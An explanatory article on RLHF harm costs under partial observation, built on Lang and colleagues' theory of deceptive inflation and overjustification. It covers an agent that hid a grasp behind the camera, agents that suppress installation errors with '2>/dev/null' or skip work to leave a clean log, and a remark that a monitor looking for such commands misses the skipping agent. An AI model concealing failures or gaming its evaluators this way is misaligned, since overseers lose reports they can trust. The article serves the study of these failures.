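# Harm costs judged by human evaluators who see only part of what an agent does

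## How a human judgment becomes a harm cost

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts toward whatever scored well. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for that score, so developers ask people to judge the agent's behaviour, then fit a formula to the judgments. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers keep two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing harm, and train the agent to maximise reward while keeping the cost under a limit. When people set the cost, it depends on the harm they can see or infer. The agent can therefore lower it by causing less harm, by hiding harm, or by putting effort into looking harmless.

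### Two experiments from 2017

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of this difficulty. A system built with DeepMind's safety team showed a person two short video clips of an agent and asked which came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to the answers, reinforcement learning trained the agent on that function, and the process repeated with new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. On a grasping task, however, the agent put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object, and the evaluators rewarded it. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

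The evaluators answered correctly about the picture they saw, so the error was not due to carelessness. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the episode as a false belief, in which the person approved because they thought the hand had closed on the ball. The approval carried good information about what the person wanted, but training applied it to the wrong event. The white lines worked because only depth was missing and somebody had noticed. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often the evaluators erred before or after the lines were added, so it is evidence that the failure can happen but offers little evidence of how common it is.

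In the same year, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested an arrangement in which the overseer missed almost nothing. A human watched every frame of three slowed-down Atari games for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent picked an action that the overseer considered catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The paper stipulated what counted as a catastrophe: letting the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could spot each of these just before it happened and avert it with a single move. A neural network trained to copy the overseer's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

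In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight caused no catastrophes, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The comparison group matters more for harm costs, because its agents were penalised for catastrophes but nobody blocked them from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The catastrophe rate fell sharply but stayed above zero. For Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that keeps learning loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. A trained agent still attempted a catastrophe in roughly one episode in eighty, but the attempts stopped when they switched off both its learning and the randomness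 in its choices. Even a penalty that tracks harm accurately can therefore fail to prevent all harm, and not every failure of a penalised agent involves concealment.

The failure in Road Runner was closer to the robot hand's. Dying at the right moment on the first level makes the game repeat part of that level, which earned the agent more points than the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, and deaths climbed back almost to the unsupervised rate. A person looking at the screen would have judged that corner correctly, but the Blocker network did not, presumably because few of its training frames resembled it. After 20 minutes of correcting labels, followed by retraining, the death rate fell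 by a factor of twenty. This is a reason to let "evaluator" cover both a person who sets the penalty and a model that stands in for the person, since the model can have blind spots that the person lacks.

Watching everything also takes a lot of human time. In Pong, the overseer needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, for a total of a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they became so rare that collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was a year or more. Robotics researchers are still working on this problem. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that systems that learn from human takeovers generally leave the monitoring to the operator, and it instead has a second learned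 agent decide when to intervene, with the human as a backstop. Because full monitoring takes so long, most evaluators will see only a sample, a summary or a single camera angle.

### Costs, budgets and multipliers

A little notation makes the two experiments comparable. The world is in some state $s$ at each step. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. One run from start to finish passes through a sequence of states $\tau = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, the *trajectory*. Each state carries a reward $r(s)$ for progress on the task and a cost $c(s)$ for harm, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 lets later steps count for less. Adding up the costs gives

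$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t).$$

The *true cost* of a trajectory is the harm the evaluator would judge it to do, by their own values, if they knew everything. For a policy $\pi$, $J_R(\pi)$ is the average total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ the average true cost over the trajectories it produces.

The standard way to combine the two is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, state it in the usual form:

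$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The number $d$, called the *harm budget*, limits the average harm per run. A budget of 1 allows a policy that causes no harm in 99 runs and a harm of 100 in the hundredth.

Training rarely enforces the limit directly. It charges the agent a price $\lambda$, the *multiplier*, for each unit of cost, so that the agent maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, and it adjusts the price as it goes. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use a typical rule. After round $k$,

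$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big),$$

cut off at zero below and at a fixed maximum above, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Take a budget of 10 and a step size of 0.05. If the current policy has an average cost of 14, the multiplier rises by 0.2 and harm becomes dearer in the next round. If the cost is 8, the multiplier falls by 0.1. The price settles, when things go well, at the level where the agent just keeps within its budget. The guarantees that Zaccaria and colleagues prove for this scheme hold on average over the whole course of training; they do not promise that any particular policy along the way, or the last one, keeps the budget.

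The rule requires a number for the cost but cannot measure harm independently. An accurate number was available in Atari, where the catastrophes were visible on the screen, but would not have been in the grasping task.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, supply the missing pieces. Their theory concerns the value of what an agent does, and it carries over to harm with a change of sign. An *observation function* $O$ says what the evaluator sees of each trajectory: for trajectory $\tau$, the evaluator sees $O(\tau)$, which might be a log file or the view from one camera. Different trajectories may look the same. The *evaluator's belief* $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $o$. The *judged cost* is the harm the evaluator then expects:

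$$\hat{C}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, C(\tau').$$

The evaluator's values enter this formula correctly, through $C$. Only the weights can be wrong.

Suppose a robot carries crates out of a storeroom, and the evaluator's camera shows only the doorway. A broken crate has a harm cost of 10. When the doorway looks clean, the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that no crate broke and a 10 per cent chance that one broke inside. The judged cost of a clean doorway is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

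| What the robot did | What the camera showed | True cost | Judged cost | Shortfall | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried every crate carefully | Clean doorway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broke a crate inside | Clean doorway | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Broke a crate in the doorway | Broken crate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This can go wrong even if the evaluator isn't naive. Suppose that when the evaluator first got to know the robot, it broke a crate out of sight in one of every ten runs that looked clean. A judged cost of 1 was then exactly right on average. But hurrying earns more reward, and if it breaks crates on the inside, where the evaluator can't see the damage, a hurried run gets the same judged cost as a careful one. Training therefore shifts the robot toward hurrying, until it breaks a crate this way on every run. The true cost is now 10 per run, but the judged cost is still 1. With a budget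 of 2, the multiplier gradually falls to zero because the judged cost is below the budget. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew the current policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would get the average right without observing anything, but they call that case unrealistic.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not fix this. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden breakage at 30 per cent. A clean doorway now has a judged cost of 3, which is over the budget, so the careful robot fails along with the careless one. The multiplier rises, but this increases the penalty on both runs equally, so the robot has no incentive to be careful. It does have an incentive to stop and turn each crate in front of the camera, which takes time and reduces the number of crates it moves.

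The averages of the last two columns over a policy's runs have names. *Concealed harm* is the expected amount by which judged cost falls short of true cost, counted only in the runs where it falls short. *Overstated harm* is the expected excess, counted only where there is one. It follows directly that for any policy

$$\text{judged cost} = \text{true cost} - \text{concealed harm} + \text{overstated harm}.$$

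An agent penalized for the left-hand side can reduce its penalty by changing any term on the right. The penalty is meant to make it lower the first term. Raising the second means concealing harm. Lowering the third means convincing the evaluator that harmless actions are harmless, which may be useful, but the agent has no reason to stop when the effort exceeds the benefit.

Harm is negative value, so overestimating an agent's value means underestimating its harm. What Lang and colleagues call "overestimation error" is therefore concealed harm, and their "underestimation error" is overstated harm. They name two failures, deceptive inflation, in which a policy gains from concealing more harm, and overjustification, in which a policy reduces the overstatement of its harm but actually performs worse.

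This model is idealised in one respect, since nobody looking at a doorway assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of states behind it. Lang and Forré, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a few features the person cares about. In the storeroom, the feature would be whether a crate broke, and the arithmetic above gives the same result.

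A related problem, the *constrained partially observable* decision process, has a confusingly similar name. In the version that Zaccaria and colleagues study, the agent has the limited view, not the evaluator. Their test case is a grid of 49 squares in which the agent learns only whether it is somewhere safe, at an edge, near a hazard, in an unsafe square or at the goal, and has to work out its position from its recent history. The cost depends on the true state, so an unsafe square costs 1 whether or not the agent could have known it was there. The error that comes from a short memory shrinks geometrically as the memory grows. In the storeroom, the robot may see everything, but its harm cost comes from a person who doesn't. Better sensors for the robot would not correct that cost, and could well make it easier for the robot to tell which corners the camera misses.

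### From comparisons to a learned cost

So far the evaluator has handed over a number. People are not good at that, and most RLHF systems ask for comparisons, from which a program has to recover the numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the technical paper behind the backflip, showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and got an answer every three to five seconds. To turn answers into scores they assumed that people choose the better clip more reliably the larger the difference is. In terms of cost, the probability that an evaluator who sees everything prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

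$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and in the RLHF literature an evaluator who follows it is called *Boltzmann-rational*. The constant $\beta$ determines how strongly differences in cost affect the evaluator's choices. With $\beta = 1$, evaluators choose evenly between two equally harmful trajectories, but they choose the less harmful one 73 per cent of the time when the costs differ by 1 and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The program then searches for the cost function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even on easy pairs.

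If the model is right and $\beta$ is known, the formula can be inverted to calculate the difference in cost between two trajectories from how evaluators split. A pair on which they split 95 to 5 must differ by about 3. Unlimited comparisons reveal every such difference, so setting one trajectory's cost to zero determines all the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove in general that when evaluators see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every possible trajectory up to a single shared constant.

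Evaluators' mistakes make it possible to infer how much two trajectories differ in harm. A person who never errs always prefers the less harmful trajectory, whether the difference is 1 or 100, so their choices reveal only how the trajectories rank. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on errors having exactly the Boltzmann form, and they think real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

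The leftover constant doesn't matter when the aim is only to find the best policy, since adding 5 to every trajectory's score leaves their order unchanged. It does matter when there is a budget, because adding 5 to every cost can push a harmless policy over the limit, and subtracting 5 can let a dangerous one in. To fix the zero point, Li and colleagues also ask whether a given trajectory is safe, and treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, also collects safety labels.

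Even then the average can come out wrong. Li and colleagues tested six simulated robot tasks, and in five of them, agents trained on a cost learned with the standard choice model ended above the true limit. The true cost was about 27 against a limit of 20 when the task was to reach a goal among obstacles, and about 51 against 40 when it was to press buttons. Agents trained on the true costs finished near 21 and 38. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to harm coming in cascades: a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more, so a few trajectories are far worse than the rest, and the standard model learns a more even spread with too low an average. The theorem about error-free evaluators is probably part of the reason too, since their framework assumes feedback without noise, and a pure ranking doesn't show how bad the worst trajectories are. Pushing the learned cost of every unsafe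 trajectory past a margin brought the true costs down to 18.5 and 37.5. Another method, which learns a yes-or-no cost from short segments, erred in the opposite direction. Its agent had a true cost of about 4 on the button task, against the limit of 40, but its return was negative because it barely did the task.

No robot in those experiments hid anything, and the safety labels followed the true cost. When an evaluator sees only part of what the agent does, $\hat{C}$ replaces $C$ in the choice formula, because people compare what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues show that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons determine the judged cost, again up to a constant. More data therefore brings the learned cost closer to the cost evaluators believe occurred. In the storeroom, the careful run and the run with a crate broken inside would get the same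 learned cost, however many clips of the doorway people compared. Lang and colleagues consider the Boltzmann assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

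## A software installer that hides its errors

An agent trained on judged harm has an incentive to make its runs look good. Lang and colleagues calculate the effects of this incentive in two small examples, in which an agent installs software by typing commands into a terminal. The agent sees the full state of the computer, but the evaluator sees only a log file. The examples use a single score, in which harm counts as negative value, instead of a separate cost and a harm budget.

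### Installing CUDA

The agent gets 1 for its first job, installing the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. It gets another 10 if the CUDA installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, suggested a reason for the loss in an interview with Filan (2024) on episode 33 of the AXRP podcast, which is that a failed installation may break something else on the computer.

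Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command. Normal logging records both successes and errors. Adding `2>/dev/null` discards any error messages, so a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The evaluator minds a hidden failure more than a reported one by $r$, so a hidden failure has a cost of $5 + r$.

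A log that shows only the drivers therefore means that the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The evaluator's suspicion, $p_H$, is the probability they give to a hidden failure. If suspicion is 0.5 and $r$ is 1, the evaluator values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, whether or not the agent hid a failure.

| What the agent did after the drivers | What the log showed | True value | Judged value |
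|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid it | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| Failed to install CUDA and logged it | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| Installed CUDA, with either command | Drivers, then CUDA | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. With normal logging, the average true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the average judged value is the same because the evaluator can always see from the log what happened. With errors hidden, the true value falls to 3, but the judged value rises to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Stopping has a true value of 1 and a judged value of −2. The evaluator would be best off with normal logging, but an agent trained on their judgments learns to hide its errors.

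How suspicious would the evaluator have to be for normal logging to win? The two commands leave the same log after a success, so only failures matter. A hidden failure has a judged value of $1 - p_H(5+r)$ and a logged one has a judged value of $-4$. Hiding looks better as long as

$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, meaning the evaluator dislikes concealment only a little, the threshold is 5/6. The agent then has no reason to report a failure unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals one. With $r = 5$, a stronger dislike, the threshold drops to one half. The threshold is this high because the innocent explanation for silence, that the agent never tried, is much better than an admitted failure. As long as the evaluator considers that explanation possible, it raises the score of every hidden failure.

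### Why training rewards the appearance

The calculation assumed that training raises judged value, which follows from how RLHF turns choices into scores. Write $G(\tau)$ for the true value of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)$ for its judged value, which the evaluator forms in the same way as judged cost. The evaluator's choices depend on differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$, but ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It looks for a value function $\tilde{G}$ that would explain the same choices under full observation, and inverting the choice formula gives

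$$\tilde{G}(\tau_1) - \tilde{G}(\tau_2) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)} = G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2).$$

The learned score $\tilde{G}$ is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant. In the CUDA example with $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers a hidden failure to a logged one 88 per cent of the time, because the judged values differ by 2. The program treats this as the true difference and scores the hidden failure 2 higher. An evaluator who knew what had happened would prefer the logged failure 73 per cent of the time.

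Reinforcement learning then optimises the policy for the highest average learned score. A policy $\pi$ has an average true value $J(\pi)$ and an average judged value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues conclude in Proposition 4.1 that, with unlimited comparisons, a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ is optimal by the standard of ordinary RLHF.

This argument holds only if a given run always produces the same observation. If the same run could leave different logs at random, the choice frequencies would average over several probabilities, and the logarithm of that average isn't the average of their logarithms. The conclusion also applies to direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. This method also settles on behaviour that fits the evaluator's choices as closely as possible, so it too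 favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each run, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

$\overline{E}^+$ is concealed harm and $\overline{E}^-$ is overstated harm, where the bar marks the average over a policy's runs. In the CUDA example, hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, because half the runs fail and each hidden failure looks better than it is by 3. Stopping has an underestimation error of 3. Normal logging has neither error.

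A policy can mislead the evaluator by raising either error and inform them by lowering either. The paper measures these changes against a reference policy, which is a policy with the highest true value. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when its overestimation error and its judged value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* when its underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. The second name refers to the overjustification effect in psychology, in which people who get an external reward for a task lose their own motivation to do it.

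Emmons illustrated both to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have asked him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. The detour slows the cleaning and annoys his parents, who are trying to watch television, but it improves their estimate of how much he has done.

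The identity for judged cost carries over with the signs reversed. At most one of a run's two errors is above zero, and it equals the gap between judged and true value, so $E^+(\tau) - E^-(\tau) = G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)$. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

For the policy that hides errors, 1.5 − 0 equals 4.5 − 3.

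The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, follows from it in a few steps. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximizes true value and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a policy that maximizes judged value. If observations are deterministic, $\pi^*$ does not maximize judged value, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not maximize true value, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

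To prove it, note that $J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) < J(\pi^*)$, because $\pi^*$ is the best in truth and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not. Likewise $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best and $\pi^*$ does not. Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ therefore widens the gap between appearance and truth:

$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] - \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big] > 0.$$

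Use the identity to replace each bracket by the errors of that policy, and rearrange:

$$\big[\overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \overline{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\overline{E}^-(\pi^*) - \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0.$$

Since the sum is positive, at least one bracket must be positive. If the overestimation bracket is positive, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has more overestimation than $\pi^*$ and also looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the underestimation bracket is positive, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has less underestimation than $\pi^*$ and is actually worse, which is overjustification.

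The theorem fails without the condition that $\pi^*$ must not also look best. In the CUDA example with suspicion at exactly 5/6, hiding errors and logging them have the same judged value, 3.5, so training may settle on either. Hiding is actually worse and has a higher overestimation error. But it does not look better than normal logging, and neither policy has any underestimation error, so hiding meets neither definition. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition, and the tie is a counterexample to that version.

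### When the best thing to do is nothing

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that no output after the driver installation means a hidden failure. The penalty $r$ is still 1.

| Policy after the drivers | True value | Judged value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
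| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent should stop, but stopping leaves the log that makes the evaluator wrongly suspect harm. To clear itself, the agent attempts the installation with full logging. The attempt fails nine times in ten, and each logged failure shows the evaluator that the agent isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, and the real harm it does lowers true value by 3.5.

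Relaxing doesn't help the evaluator either. Once suspicion falls below 5/6, hiding errors looks better than logging them, and the agent goes back to `2>/dev/null`. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log. An agent that hides its errors leaves the same log when it fails, but sometimes it succeeds, and then the log shows a working CUDA installation. Its judged value exceeds that of stopping by

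$$p\,\big(10 + p_H(5+r)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, so hiding beats stopping whenever success is possible at all.

Filan raised a related problem in the interview. If he believes a robot is probably deceptive, it will overjustify, and if he believes it is almost certainly honest, it will deceive him, so he has to find a belief that produces a robot matching that belief. In the CUDA example, this search can go badly. Suppose the agent always stops and the evaluator has correctly learned that silence is innocent. With suspicion at zero, stopping has a judged value of 1 and hiding errors has 2, so training moves the agent to hiding. If the evaluator then becomes certain that silence means a hidden failure, hiding drops to −3.4 and stopping to −5, and the agent moves to the logged installation, at −2.5. From then on the log always shows a success or an error, and without silent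 logs the evaluator never sees evidence that would reduce the suspicion.

Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had thought about choosing the evaluator's beliefs to get better behaviour from training, but had not analysed how training might reach a good balance. Making the evaluator suspicious works when installation succeeds half the time, because any belief above 5/6 produces normal logging, but no belief does so when installation succeeds one time in ten.

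### Installing NumPy

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python, which is worth 1, and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one is worth −1. By default the log records only errors, so if it shows nothing after Python is installed, either NumPy installed without errors or the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also add a `--verbose` flag, which logs a successful installation in detail. The evaluator would rather not read this detail, so it reduces the value of a successful installation by $r = 1$.

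In this example, the installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator's trust, $p_D$, is the probability they give to a quiet success. They judge a silent log to be worth $1 + 5p_D$.

| Policy after Python | True value | Judged value, trust 0.1 | Judged value, trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with default logging | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
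| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

With a distrustful evaluator the agent uses verbose logging. This is overjustification: the agent gives up 0.5 of true value so that the evaluator does not mistake its successes for idleness. With a trusting evaluator the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for an installation that it never attempted, which is deceptive inflation. In general, verbose logging has a judged value of $p(6-r)$ and skipping has one of $1 + 5p_D$, so skipping looks better when

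$$p_D > \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}.$$

With these numbers the threshold is 0.3, which most people would regard as rather low trust.

The evaluator never rates default logging highest, even though it is the best policy. Default logging produces the favourable silent log only when the installation succeeds and shows an error otherwise, whereas skipping the installation produces a silent log every time. This is a problem even when the evaluator's trust is well founded. An evaluator who has watched an honest agent use default logging has learned that a silent log means success, and with trust at 1 the agent gains most by doing nothing.

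The agent that skips NumPy breaks nothing, suppresses no messages and takes no step that a monitor looking for tampering would notice. A check that searched only for commands like `2>/dev/null` would catch the agent in the CUDA example but miss this one.

### Checking the thresholds by simulation

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a synthetic evaluator that followed the choice formula exactly and supplied a choice probability for every pair of runs. The CUDA example has eight possible runs, which make 28 pairs. A program used logistic regression, with 113,400 updates, to fit a reward to each state of the computer, and then computed the best policy for those rewards.

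In each of the four cases described above (CUDA at high and low odds of success, NumPy with low and high trust), all ten training runs produced the predicted policy. Further runs fixed the chance of success at 0.5 and varied both the penalty and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, there were four mismatches, in which the formula predicted that the agent would skip NumPy but the agent used verbose logging.

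These mismatches may arise because the theory lets the learned score take any value for each whole run, while the program learned one reward per state and added them up. The evaluator's judgments fit such a sum exactly in the CUDA example but cannot in the NumPy example. With trust at 0.9, a run that installs Python and stops has a judged value of 5.5, and a run that fails at NumPy without installing Python has a judged value of −1. Adding these gives 4.5 for a run that installs Python and then fails at NumPy, but the evaluator can see that this run is worth 0. The fitted rewards therefore cannot match every judgment, and they make skipping look worse and a risky installation look better than the theory assumes. All four errors went in that direction.

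The simulation is good evidence that the algebra is right and that a standard learning procedure finds the predicted policies. It used no human feedback and no commands written by a language model, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Deception without intent

The term "deceptive inflation" applies even though nobody in these examples intends to deceive. The paper follows Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A higher overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and a higher judged value represents the pursuit. An agent can meet both conditions without knowing that an evaluator exists. It only has to try `2>/dev/null` by chance and receive better scores when it does.

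Filan pointed out that under this definition an agent's guilt can depend on the incompetence of the person watching. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training has produced the behaviour. He gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Doing this once would be an accident, but if it earns approval, training will make the robot open the door repeatedly, and the false belief then explains why it does so.

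Ignoring the agent's intent seems right when setting a harm cost, because a failed installation does the same damage, and the evaluator misses the same amount of it, whatever went on inside the agent. Intent would matter for predicting how the agent behaves in a new setting. An agent that learned one useful suffix by trial and error may be harmless elsewhere, while an agent that models its evaluator could find a way to hide errors in a system it has never used.

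The reference policy is harder to defend. Doing nothing leaves people ignorant of many things, and Emmons gave the example of a robot that could have read out page 79 of the phone book and didn't. Calling this deception would be silly, so the definition covers only beliefs about value and compares the agent with one that does the task as well as possible. But Filan noticed that the best policy might also teach the evaluator things that are hard to explain, so an ordinary agent could count as deceptive just because it explains less.

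Emmons said that the authors had considered letting users choose any reference policy but decided against it because the choice changes the definition's meaning so much. He also believed, but had not checked, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference. The CUDA example confirms that it does. When installation rarely succeeds and the evaluator is suspicious, training selects the pointless logged installation. This policy has a lower overestimation error than hiding errors and the same underestimation error, so it shows neither failure relative to that reference, although it is far from the best the agent could do.

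The result also holds for policies that aren't optimal. Lang and colleagues prove it as a lemma about any two policies, one of which is worse but looks better. If a round of training raises a system's ratings but lowers its real performance, the trained system must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the version before training. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the best possible system would have done.

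### Being misjudged and being wrong

The theorem guarantees at least one of the two failures, and both can occur together. In the NumPy example with a trusting evaluator, skipping NumPy is clearly deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification because it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than default logging. Default logging has a small underestimation error of 0.25, because the evaluator still assigns a 10% probability to idleness when the installation succeeds, while skipping has none. The name "overjustification" fits this case poorly, since an agent that skips the work does little to justify itself. The labels describe changes in two averages, so finding out how an agent misled its evaluator still requires looking at what it did.

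A gap between judged and true value does not prove bad behaviour. Example D.7 shows that the size and direction of the gap are independent of whether the agent made the best choice. The agent picks one of four outcomes, but some choices can lead to a different outcome from the one picked. The evaluator cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*, and considers both members of a pair equally likely. In the first two rows, choosing *d* leads to *b* one time in a hundred. Choosing *a* in the third row, or *b* in the fourth, leads to *d* half the time. The numbers below are illustrative and satisfy the paper's conditions.

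| Values of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Agent's choice | True value | Judged value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −100, 6, 4 | *c* | 6 | 5 | *a* |
| 10, −100, 6, 12 | *c* | 6 | 9 | *d* |
| 10, 8, 2, 0 | *b* | 8 | 9 | *b* |
| 10, 8, 2, 0 | *a* | 10 | 9 | *a* |

In the first row, the agent wrongly picks *c* because *a* looks exactly like the disastrous *b*, and the evaluator underrates that choice. The second row differs only in the value of *d*. The agent again picks *c* to avoid anything that might be *b* or look like it, but this time the evaluator overrates the choice. In the third row, the evaluator overrates a choice that is the best one. Training does not reward the agent for misleading people as such. Checking a sample of ratings against the facts will therefore show how far off the evaluators are, but not whether the agent passed over a better option.

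This is consistent with the theorem, which is about how the errors change relative to the best policy. In the first row, the evaluator underestimates *a* by 55 and *c* by 1. Choosing *c* instead of *a* reduces the underestimation and lowers the true value, so it counts as overjustification.

The agent also has an incentive to hide bad events it did not cause. In Example D.6, a run starts at random in one of three states, *a*, *b* or *c*. From *a* the agent can go through *b* or straight to *c*. From *b* the run always continues to *c*, where it stays. The evaluator recognises *c* but cannot tell *a* from *b*. Suppose *a* is worth −10, *b* is worth 1 and *c* is worth 0, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a single unclear state before *c* is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. After starting in *a*, the agent should go through *b* to collect the extra 0.9. But two unclear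 states in a row can only mean that the run began in *a*, so the evaluator values that run at −9.1. If the agent goes straight to *c*, the evaluator sees only one unclear state and values the run at −4.5, so the agent gives up the 0.9 to hide its bad start.

When *a* is worth 10 and *b* is worth −1, the incentive reverses, and the agent takes the detour through *b*, giving up 0.9 to prove that it had a good start. Similarly, a harm penalty can teach an agent to cover up damage that was already there when it arrived.

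### Is proof worth its price?

Filan suggested to Emmons that it sounds good for an agent to take trouble to keep people informed. A developer who worries about what an AI system is doing, or who wants to design a better one, might happily give up some performance for that. Emmons agreed that overjustification isn't a new danger in itself. He described it as a trade-off between two things people want, and accepted the description of it as a tax on caution, since people who won't trust the agent blindly have to give up some performance to get evidence. It resembles what economists call costly signalling, in which someone makes a sacrifice to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons said the difference is that here the evaluator bears the loss, while the agent's own score goes up.

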